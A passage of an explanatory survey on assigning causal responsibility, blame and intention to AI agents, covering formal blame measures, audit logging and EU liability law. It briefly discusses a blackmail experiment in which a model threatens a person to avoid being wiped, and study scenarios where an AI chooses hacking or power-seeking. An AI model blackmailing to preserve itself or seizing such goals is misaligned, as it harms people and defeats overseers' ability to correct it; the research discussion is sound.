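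The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions. This was equally true whether or not the writers had been told the car was self-driving. Even when the researchers asked people only to describe what the car did, 38% of the descriptions mentioned a purpose.

Explanations that gave mechanical causes, describing how the situation influenced the car, scored about as well as explanations of its purpose, and 73% of all the explanations combined at least two kinds. Counterfactual descriptions of what would have made the car act differently, such as "if there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped", scored lowest, though by a small margin. But a counterfactual can also convey a purpose, as in "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians". CEMA's answers about travel time take this form.

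An explanation that people like may not help them predict what an agent will do. Gyevnar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Celar and Byrne with a program that judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving. Explanations such as "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" helped participants predict the program's decisions, and participants found them more satisfying than explanations that simply stated the cause. However, that program followed a simple rule, and neither driving study tested whether explanations helped people predict or correct a car's behaviour.

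There is better evidence that diagnoses can help software correct itself. For example, AgenTracer's feedback improved the performance of multi-agent systems, although this doesn't show that a person could have used the feedback in the same way.

### Causes of a choice and reasons for it

One objection to all these methods is that knowing an action was responsible for an outcome does not explain why the agent chose it. The refund agent's decision may be entirely responsible for the shop's loss, but that does not explain why the agent made it. Kekić and colleagues' method has this limitation because it explains the reward a policy earns, not why the policy acts as it does.

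An investigator can partly answer the objection by treating the choice as the outcome. They can change the customer's message or add the shop's rules and measure how often the agent still grants the refund. CEMA's second regression and the blackmail experiment both explain choices this way.

But some causes of a choice are not reasons for it. The psychologist Bertram Malle distinguishes the beliefs and desires on which a person acts from background influences, such as mood or culture, and from whatever enabled the action to succeed. If a long conversation makes a language model more likely to grant refunds, the length is a cause of the decision but not the agent's reason for it.

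An investigator can test a claim about an agent's purpose by blocking its usual way of achieving that purpose and checking whether it tries another. If the support agent granted the refund to placate the customer, it should try something else when refunds are unavailable, such as offering a voucher. If it was only doing what the message asked, it has no reason to look for a substitute. One substitute could be a coincidence, so the investigator should block several options. Consistent results would justify describing the agent as having that purpose, whether or not it has anything like a human desire.

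The same approach would test the self-preservation explanation more directly than deleting sentences does. An investigator could remove the planned wipe from the emails but keep the affair, or give the model a harmless way to prevent the wipe. If the model blackmails Kyle to save itself, either change should make the threats much rarer.

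## From causal responsibility to blame

Whether an agent deserves blame for an outcome it caused depends on what it knew, what else it could have done and what it intended. We would hesitate to blame the support agent for an improper refund if it could not have known the refund was improper because the order record gave the wrong date of purchase, or if the shop's software did not let it refuse. We would judge it more harshly if it had intended to cost the shop money.

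People's judgements seem to follow a similar order. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, summarise Malle's theory of blame, in which people first identify a cause and then ask whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, they consider its reasons; if not, they ask whether it could have prevented the outcome and had a duty to do so. A good enough reason can remove blame even though the agent still caused the outcome. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) point out that a marksman's fatal shot may be reasonable if the victim would otherwise have endangered the marksmen or their colleagues.

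### Degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern bring in knowledge by averaging. They take every situation the agent considered possible before it acted, work out the degree of responsibility its action would have in each, and weight these by the agent's probabilities:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain that his rifle held blanks could have a responsibility of 1 and a blame of 0.

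The same calculation works for an agent that approves a refund without checking the shop's rules. A second agent is certain to approve it too. The first agent doesn't know whether the refund is improper, or whether the shop requires one approval or two:

| Situation | Degree of responsibility for an improper payment | Agent's own belief | Belief after reading the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund is proper | 0 | 80% | 0% |
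| Improper, both approvals needed | 1 | 15% | 75% |
| Improper, either approval is enough | 1/2 | 5% | 25% |

The agent's degree of blame is 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.175 given its own beliefs, and 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875 given the beliefs it would have had after reading the rules.

Which of these two numbers to use depends on the standard the agent is held to. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 relative to what the doctor believed, but high relative to what the doctor would have believed after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. An investigator could judge a software agent against the information that was in its context or that it could have found with one permitted lookup, which is also easier to establish than what the agent believed.

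Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definition of blame. They say President Truman was partly to blame, in this sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that deciding whether the bombing was morally wrong would also require comparing it with his alternatives.

### The cost of avoiding the outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also base blame on what else the agent could have done and what the agent would have had to sacrifice to do it. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death, even though he could have prevented it.

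Let P(a) be the probability of the outcome if the agent takes action a, and c(a) the cost of that action. The blameworthiness of a relative to an alternative a′ is

max(0, P(a) − P(a′)) × [N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))] / N

where N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. A larger N makes cost matter less. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives.

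Suppose the support agent pays a refund at once, when it could have looked up the rules or asked a manager:

| Action | Chance of an improper refund | Cost | Blameworthiness of paying at once, N = 10 | Blameworthiness of paying at once, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 50% | 0 | – | – |
| Look up the rules | 10% | 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Ask a manager | 0% | 6 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

With N = 10, the agent's blameworthiness is 0.36, for not looking up the rules. With N = 100, it is 0.47, for not asking a manager. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective. The right weight is even less clear for software, because the manager's time and the delay are costs to the shop and its customers, not to the agent.

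Blame can be assessed using probabilities other than the agent's own. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not accept that estimate as an excuse.

Their definition can assign little blame to every member of a group. If each of many fishermen justifiably expects the rest to overfish, no single fisherman could have saved the stock by fishing less, so each one's blameworthiness is close to 0. Together they could have saved it, so the group's blameworthiness is close to 1. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, therefore start with the blameworthiness of groups and then divide it among individuals with a standard method from cooperative game theory.

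### A formal test of intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values each result. Roughly, they count an outcome as intended if the agent would have had no reason to act had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. He gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and loses 200 if he goes to jail. Louis intended Rufus's death but not Sibella's, because he would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but would still plant it if Sibella were.

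Now suppose Louis gains 50 from each death. He would still plant the bomb even if one of the two victims were going to die anyway, so by the simple test he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would leave the agent with no reason to act if they were going to happen anyway. Here that set contains both deaths, so Louis intended both.

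Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on how finely the investigator describes events. In the trolley problem, someone pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one man. That person did not intend the death, because saving the five was reason enough to pull the lever. In another version, the side track loops back to the five, and they survive only because the man's body stops the trolley. Here the person intended only to hit the man if the investigator models hitting him and killing him as separate events, but intended to kill him if they are modelled as one event.

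### Beckers's account of moral responsibility

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives an agent a blameworthiness of 0 if it is certain that an outcome will happen whatever it does, even if it wanted the outcome. They defend this with the example of a voter who helps elect a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway. They think 0 would be reasonable if the army were certain to succeed, but in practice nobody could be certain of that.

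In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) finds this result unacceptable. If two assassins shoot a victim, each convinced that the other's shot will be fatal, then by their own estimates neither changed the probability of death, so neither counts as responsible. Two software agents could escape responsibility in the same way if either's approval were enough for a refund and each knew that the other approved everything. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could reply that the pair is blameworthy as a group. They also never combine their definitions into a single definition of moral responsibility, so Beckers is criticising a combination that he made himself.

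Under his own definition, an agent that had control over its action is responsible for an outcome if:

- its action caused the outcome, according to his Counterfactual NESS test
- it believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

Both assassins are responsible because each could have avoided causing the death without making it more likely.

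The order of priority in the last condition matters. Beckers describes an assassin who can turn on a switch that makes a bomb certain to explode. If he leaves it off, the bomb has a 60% chance of exploding because of someone else's switch. Because of the wiring, turning his switch on lowers his own chance of being a cause of the explosion from 60% to 40%. In an older account, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees consider only whether the agent minimised its chance of being a cause, so they would not hold him responsible if he turned the switch on. Beckers would, because turning it on makes the explosion more likely.

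Beckers also objects to using the Halpern-Pearl definition for the causal part. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not pull the trigger, and C shoots the prisoner, but C would have held back if B had pulled the trigger. The prisoner would have lived if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, so the Halpern-Pearl definition counts the loading as part of a cause. Beckers considers this a mistake, since nobody fired that gun. Under his test, loading it could contribute to a sufficient set of conditions only if B had fired.

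He extends the definition to a degree of responsibility, which is mainly the amount by which the action raised the probability of the outcome in the agent's own estimate. Take the earlier pair of agents, one approving 90% of refunds and the other 10%, and suppose that each knows the other's habits and both approve this one:

| Approvals needed | Agent that usually approves | Agent that rarely approves |
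|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either one | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When the payment needs both approvals, the agent that usually approves expected its approval to achieve little, because the other agent would probably refuse. When either approval is enough, the agent that rarely approves expected the payment to go out anyway. Beckers notes that people's judgements reversed in the same way in an experiment by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado.

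His definition covers responsibility, which he regards as necessary but not sufficient for blame. He leaves harm, costs and possibly intention to later work, so a complete account of blame would need something like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's additions.

### Inferring intention from a policy

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intention requires the agent's utilities, which an investigator usually can't read from a trained network. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use only the agent's policy and a model of its surroundings. For each state in the trace, they compute three probabilities of the event in question, such as a collision:

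- P<sub>max</sub>, the highest that any reasonable policy could achieve from that state
- P<sub>min</sub>, the lowest
- P<sub>π</sub>, the probability under the agent's own policy.

The *scope of agency*, P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>, measures how much the agent could influence the event. The *intention quotient* is (P<sub>π</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>) / (P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>). It is 1 if the agent did as much as possible to bring the event about and 0 if it did as much as possible to avoid it.

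For example, suppose a car approaches a pedestrian and then reaches a patch of ice:

| State | P<sub>min</sub> | P<sub>π</sub> | P<sub>max</sub> | Scope of agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ice | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| On the ice | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The scope of agency for a whole trace is the plain average, which is 0.50 in this example. The intention quotient is an average weighted by the scope of agency, because behaviour is weak evidence of intention when the agent has little influence. In this example, the intention quotient is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.

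Cano Córdoba and colleagues draw a conclusion only if the average scope of agency is at least 0.5. They count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. The quotient in the example is between these thresholds, so they would draw no conclusion. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) suggests adjusting the thresholds to the standard of proof, which is higher in a criminal trial than in most civil cases.

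The published case study simulates a car that hits a pedestrian on a crossing. A parked truck blocked the car's view, and the road was slippery. The recorded run had a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of agency of only 0.18, too low for any conclusion. The researchers therefore kept the movements that led to the collision and varied the conditions, such as how slippery the road was and whether the truck was there. With 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope of agency was 0.50. They concluded there was evidence of intention.

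This answer was correct, because the researchers had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. They also tested two other driving policies in the same scene. One had a quotient of 0.14 after 26 scenarios, which is evidence against intention. The other still had a quotient of 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and the result was inconclusive.

An outcome can have a high quotient whether it was an aim or a side effect. Pulling the lever in the original trolley problem raises the man's chance of dying from 0 to 1, so the quotient for his death is 1, although by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test the person did not intend it. A car trained only to arrive quickly might endanger pedestrians almost as much as one trained to hit them. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only to find incomplete evidence of intention, partly because we can't tell from a policy what the agent believed. The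 method also needs a correct model of the agent's surroundings. The model in the case study had about 120,000 states, and nobody has a comparable model of everything a language-model agent might encounter.

### How people divide responsibility in a group

*Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010) reports the first experimental test of the Chockler-Halpern degree of responsibility. Each of 69 participants played ten rounds of a game with three computer players. In each round, everyone had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. The participant then learned whether the team had won and rated each player's responsibility from 0 to 10.

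The rule for winning differed between three groups of participants. In one group, the team lost if the players' errors added up to more than 6. In another, it lost if any player was off by more than 2. In the third, it won if at least one player was exactly right.

The researchers compared the ratings with three predictions, the simplest being the size of the player's own error. The table shows all three for a round lost under the rule that nobody may be off by more than 2:

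| Player | Size of error | Chockler-Halpern degree × 10 | But-for test |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Toby | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Mark | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kathy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Chockler-Halpern degree predicted the ratings best, with a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for the size of the error. It was the best predictor for 52 participants, and the size of the error was best for the other 17. But people's ratings rose gradually with a player's error, whereas the Chockler-Halpern degree jumps once an error crosses the threshold. Participants seem to have considered both whether a player made a difference and how badly the player did.

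*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reports three later experiments in which people blamed a team member more when a *complement* succeeded than when a *substitute* did. A complement is a teammate who must succeed along with the member for the team to win, and a substitute is one whose success can replace the member's. If only the complement succeeds, the member's failure may be all that prevented the team from winning.

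People also distinguish between making a decision and carrying it out. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), participants read about one company that made the decisions about a faulty oil rig and another that installed it. They held the company that made the decisions more responsible. This is consistent with blaming the support agent's decision rather than its payment call.

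### Experiments on AI agency, misuse and misalignment

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked how people judge a human and an AI system that cause harm together. They ran five online studies with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Every scenario ended with someone hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how far each party caused the losses and how much blame it deserved, from 0 to 100. The second and third studies gave these averages:

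| Scenario | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack, AI does it | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks AI for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides to seek power and chooses hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells human to hack, human does it | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks human for money, human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

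When a user misused the AI, participants blamed the user much more, by 0.96 standard deviations. When the AI chose the hacking itself, they blamed the AI more, by a little under half a standard deviation. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference.

Reversing the roles showed that people blamed a human more than an AI for the same action. The average blame rating for choosing to hack was 94 for a human and 74 for an AI. For following an instruction to hack, it was 87 for a human and 47 for an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse.

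The fourth study added a developer who had either ignored a failed security test or not run one. Participants gave the developer high ratings as a cause, although the developer was far removed from the hacking. Their ratings of the user fell, especially when the user had only asked for money, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

In the fifth study, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, participants blamed the tool more than the language model (79 versus 70). This seems to conflict with the oil rig result, but the scenario described the tool as acting autonomously, so participants may not have seen it as merely following the plan.

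These results cover only one kind of crime, and earlier findings vary by setting. According to Carro and Lagnado's review, people have blamed self-driving systems more than humans, blamed a farming robot less than a person or company that made the same decision, and judged humans and AI about equally in healthcare.

### Where formal scores and human judgements differ

In the misuse scenario, participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without the user (24 out of 100) and without the AI (22), yet they gave the user nearly twice as much blame. A score based only on whether each party made a difference would treat the two alike. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would too if acting otherwise had been equally easy for both, unless the investigator assumed that the AI could not have refused.

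Describing the AI as two components also lowered the average rating of the user as a cause from 51 to 25, although the user had made the same request. If the hacking depended on that request, the request's Chockler-Halpern degree would be 1 in both versions. There is little reason to change the formal score to match people's ratings here, because the number of parts in an AI does not affect what the user did. By contrast, the triangle game gives a good reason to consider the size of a mistake as well as whether it crossed a threshold.

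Asking a language model to assign blame would not reliably reproduce human judgements either. Yu and colleagues gave 32 models 7,639 questions about who was responsible or deserved blame, with four possible answers from "no" to "high". They kept only questions on which two psychology experts agreed. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the experts 58% of the time. Most models were less accurate about blame than about responsibility, which Yu and colleagues attribute to blame requiring finer judgements about excuses and moral severity.

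### Whether an AI system can deserve blame

Beckers argues that a definition of responsibility for AI should require only minimal agency. Philosophers disagree about what control and free will require of people, but he proposes that an AI system controls any action that results from its program operating correctly. Under his definition, a system is morally responsible for an outcome if it controlled its action, the action caused the outcome, and it expected an alternative to be safer. Supporters can add that a system may act in ways its users and developers could not foresee. If only people can be responsible, nobody may be responsible for what such a system does. This problem is called the *responsibility gap*.

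The opposing argument is that an AI system can run correctly without choosing freely. Carro and Lagnado describe autonomy as a necessary condition for responsibility, and an AI that carries out an instruction may have had no real freedom to refuse it. Beckers's conditions are also easy to meet. Under them, a chess program that loses its queen after choosing a move it rated as risky would be responsible for the loss, but few people would think it deserved moral criticism. On this view, only those who can understand why an action was wrong and answer for it should be blamed, and an AI system's faults are reasons to criticise the people who built or used it.

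Cano Córdoba and colleagues use an agent's apparent intentions in this second way. They suggest holding manufacturers to a higher standard if their agents harm people intentionally than if the harm is negligent or accidental.

The experiments show that people are willing to blame an AI system, and that they can do so without excusing its developer. The experiments don't settle whether the AI deserves blame, because participants may have used "blame" to mean that the system was at fault, as they might say of a defective brake. The disagreement over whether an AI can deserve blame is mostly about what blame is for, and better estimates of causation or intention would not resolve it.

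The tests for blame also apply to the people behind the system, although the result depends on which outcome the investigator chooses. Suppose a developer skips a cheap security test that would have lowered the chance of the system hacking someone from 0.05% to 0.001% per run. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, the developer's blameworthiness for a hack in one particular run is only about 0.0005. But over 10,000 independent runs, the test would have lowered the chance of at least one hack from 99% to 10%, so the developer's blameworthiness for that outcome is about 0.9.

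## What records must contain to trace an outcome to the people behind an agent

A trace of an agent's steps does not by itself show which people or companies should take the blame or pay compensation. Re-running the support agent might show that its decision to grant the refund was entirely responsible for the shop's loss, but that score would not identify who was involved. A customer wrote the message the agent was reading, the shop wrote the agent's instructions, a developer trained the model, and another company supplied the payment tool.

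An investigator can test each party's contribution by changing it and re-running the agent. Removing a false claim from the customer's message might prevent the refund, and so might clearer instructions or a different model. If each change alone would have prevented the refund, the customer, the shop and the developer are all but-for causes of the same loss. The investigator then needs a further rule to choose among them or divide the loss.

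Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes one such rule, the *Downstream Principle*. Whoever receives something and is free to refuse it is responsible for accepting it. The language model is responsible for how it responds to a prompt, the agent is responsible for acting on that response, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. In the refund example, the owner is the shop. The rule is simple but can be harsh. Burgess holds that an agent must reject a tool's results if they are false, yet a support agent may be unable to tell that an order record gives the wrong date.

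### A delegation chain with no beginning

Sometimes the log does not identify everyone who took part. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agent A delegates a task to agent B. Agent B uses a third-party skill, an add-on that extends what an agent can do, and the skill calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call to the service, but not that A started the task or that the system selected the skill during the run.

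This log doesn't show whether A asked for the sensitive data or the skill turned a harmless request from A into a broader one, so a reader would probably suspect whoever operates B. If the log contains B's input, an investigator can re-run B with a different request. This could establish that the request caused the disclosure without establishing who sent it.

Nian and colleagues define an action's responsibility chain as running from whoever carried it out back to whoever started the task. They propose two measures of how much of this chain an auditor can recover:

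- **Attribution completeness** is the fraction of relevant actions for which the whole chain is recoverable.
- **Attribution chain depth** is the average number of links recoverable, counting back from the action and stopping at the first gap.

Suppose an employee gave A the task. If we leave out the skill for simplicity, the chain for the call is B, A, employee, but we can recover only B from the log. In the same run, A also looked up a file for the employee, and we can recover both A and the employee from the log for that action. Attribution completeness is then 1/2, and the chain depth is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5.

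The depth is hard to interpret alone, because a run with shorter chains could have a depth of 1.5 with nothing missing. Because counting stops at the first gap, the call would still count for only one link if the log recorded the employee but not A. Even a complete chain shows only who asked whom, so the investigator still has to find out whether each request made a difference.

A system can record every tool call with little delay. Nian and colleagues describe a program called Aegis that checks each call before it runs and adds a digitally signed entry to the log, which makes later tampering detectable. Aegis typically took 8.3 milliseconds per call. However, it recorded the immediate caller and the session more reliably than the chain of delegation behind them, which the example lacks.

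If the log is lost, the text itself may still help show which agent wrote it. Another of the group's methods embeds a hidden statistical signal in each agent's text as the agent writes. In tests with four to six agents, it matched 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, it attributed text to the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The method can identify which agent wrote a passage but not who requested it, and it works only if someone set up the signal beforehand.

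### What an investigator needs from the record

Knowing the whole chain is not enough to estimate anyone's effect on the outcome. Mahale therefore works backwards from the estimates to a specification of what a provider must record. The table shows the main items and what an investigator loses without each one:

| Missing item | What the investigator can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Order of the steps, and whose output each step used | Estimate any step's effect, because it is unclear what to hold fixed |
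| Exact input to a step | Restart the agent from what it saw, so the step's total effect is out of reach |
| Actions and outputs | Compare an alternative with the real action, or pin later actions to estimate a direct effect |
| Fixed rule for scoring the outcome | Separate a change in the outcome from a change in how someone judged it |
| Source of each random choice | Estimate a total effect with the same later noise, or the mediated effect that depends on it |
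| Probabilities of the options at each choice | Use maximal coupling, so estimates of mediated effects become less precise |
| Model version, serving software and hardware | Tell a real effect from a difference caused by the replay system |
| Tool results and the outside data behind them | Estimate what would have happened in this run, because the re-run may face a different world |
| Which tools are safe to run again | Re-run steps that use those tools without risking a second payment or deletion |

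Mahale considers the source of each random choice the most important item to plan for, because including it takes no effort at the design stage and nobody can add it afterwards. It helps to distinguish decisive steps from inert ones. The probabilities take the most resources to record, since a language model has a probability for every token it might choose.

According to Mahale, most monitoring software already records enough to reconstruct the order of an agent's steps, but far less than is needed to replay them. A company that rents its model from another may be unable to produce a replayable record alone, because the model's host controls the random numbers and the serving software. Mahale therefore requires either one party that is responsible for the whole trace, or a shared identifier that links every party's records, with documentation of who holds which part.

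A complete record makes an estimate possible but does not ensure that the estimate is accurate, and no provider has yet tried to meet the specification. Full traces may also contain customers' private messages. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with the data-protection principle of keeping as little personal data as possible, but they do not resolve the conflict.

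### From a causal signal to each party's share

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a way to get from such a record to a share of responsibility for each party. *Provenance* here means a record of how each component and each party contributed to what the agent did. The method has four parts:

1. List the parties and the components that each one developed, deployed or maintained.
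2. Estimate each party's causal contribution, κ. This is the probability of the harm in the actual run minus its probability if that party's decisions were removed or neutralised.
3. Set the contribution to zero if a reasonably informed party in that role could not have foreseen the harm. This prevents a company from escaping responsibility by neglecting to investigate.
4. Give the remaining parties shares in proportion to their contributions. Anything left over goes to institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed the gap and did not.

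A party's share can also be split into dimensions such as law, professional standards and ethics, with weights that people choose for each setting.

The formula does not determine a unique set of shares. Suppose neutralising the shop's careless instructions would lower the chance of an improper refund by 0.6, and neutralising the developer's contribution would lower it by 0.3. If both could have foreseen the problem, the shop's share must be twice the developer's. Shares of 67% and 33% meet this condition and leave nothing for institutions, but so do shares of 40% and 20%, which leave institutions 40%. Both sets are possible because the institutional share is defined as whatever remains.

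Redundant causes are also a problem. If two companies each made a mistake that alone was enough to cause the harm, both contributions are zero and all the responsibility is assigned to institutions. A Shapley value would divide it between the companies.

Hu and colleagues illustrate their approach with WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on websites. They trained a monitor to warn when a run was about to fail, then simplified it into a small set of states that a person can inspect. One warning state was a badly chosen search query, which had a risk score of 0.510 and typically appeared 25% of the way through a run. Another was a detour to an outside search engine, which had a risk score of 0.434 and typically appeared 40% of the way through.

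Hu and colleagues trace the bad query to the skill's developer, who had not specified the limits of the search, and the detour to the platform's operator, who had not restricted where the agent could go. They assign some responsibility to the agent's developer for deploying the combination without testing it and almost none to the user, and they treat the rest as institutional. They do not calculate numerical shares.

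The risk scores could not supply those shares, because they predict failure without comparing the run with one in which a party acted differently. For training, Hu and colleagues labelled a partial run as a warning case if the run failed within a fixed number of further steps. A symptom can therefore score as highly as a cause. The state for an explicit error message, such as "out of stock", scores 0.548, higher than either state in the example, although such a message is more likely to report a problem than to create one.

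The scores don't show which party was responsible either. A bad query could come from the skill, the model or a vague request from the user, and only a test that changes one of these at a time could tell them apart. Hu and colleagues describe κ as a theoretical anchor and their experiments as preliminary. The monitor could still be useful for choosing which steps to re-run.

### The EU AI Act

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, but not to a causal analysis. Article 86 of the AI Act, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system of a kind listed in Annex III, except for one category. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person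 can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

Credit assessment is on the list, so a rejected loan applicant could use this right. The bank might explain that an agent recommended refusal, an employee confirmed it, and the main reason was a history of missed payments. Article 86 does not require the bank to say which retrieval or tool call changed the recommendation. Mahale points out that the duty falls on the organisation using the system, not on the provider that built it and knows most about how it works.

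Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not yet apply, so people may dispute how much force the right has until they do. Under the text reproduced by DATUREX (2024), a German data-protection firm, the article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Any model of system already on the market by the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new duties unless its design changes significantly.

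On Mahale's reading, Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A provider could therefore meet this requirement with a log that cannot support a replay. Providers must keep the logs for at least six months and the technical documentation for ten years. A European standard on logging may eventually require more, but its draft is not public.

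According to Mahale, providers must already investigate serious incidents, and before informing the authorities they must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order some companies to retain data, including those whose systems run on their own general-purpose models. Such an order can preserve existing logs, but it can't recover random choices that nobody recorded.

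### The Product Liability Directive

Causation matters more directly in claims for compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It lets people claim for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use professionally. The shop could not use it to recover a mistaken refund, but a customer might have a claim if an agent deleted their family photos.

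The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant has to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The directive then makes proof easier in several situations:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
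- The court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that what they cannot fully prove is likely.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. If the defendant withholds a log, the court presumes a defect but does not automatically presume causation. The disclosure duty covers only evidence that exists, and the directive does not require manufacturers to keep a trace. A manufacturer still has a reason to keep one, because re-running the agent from it could help show that the suspected defect made no difference.

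Under the directive, the link that matters is between a defect and the damage. Like Articles 12 and 86 of the AI Act, the directive does not require a causal score for each step. A defect might affect many steps, or none that an investigator would call decisive.

Under the directive, the manufacturer is liable, including for a defective component it chose to integrate, and the component's manufacturer can be liable too. A business that builds an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer, but one that uses somebody else's agent generally does not. Volunteers who publish free, open-source skills outside any commercial activity are exempt.

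If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any one of them. An outsider's part in causing the damage, such as planting an instruction, does not reduce what a company owes, although the claimant's own fault may. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law, and estimates of how much each component contributed to the damage could be useful at that stage.
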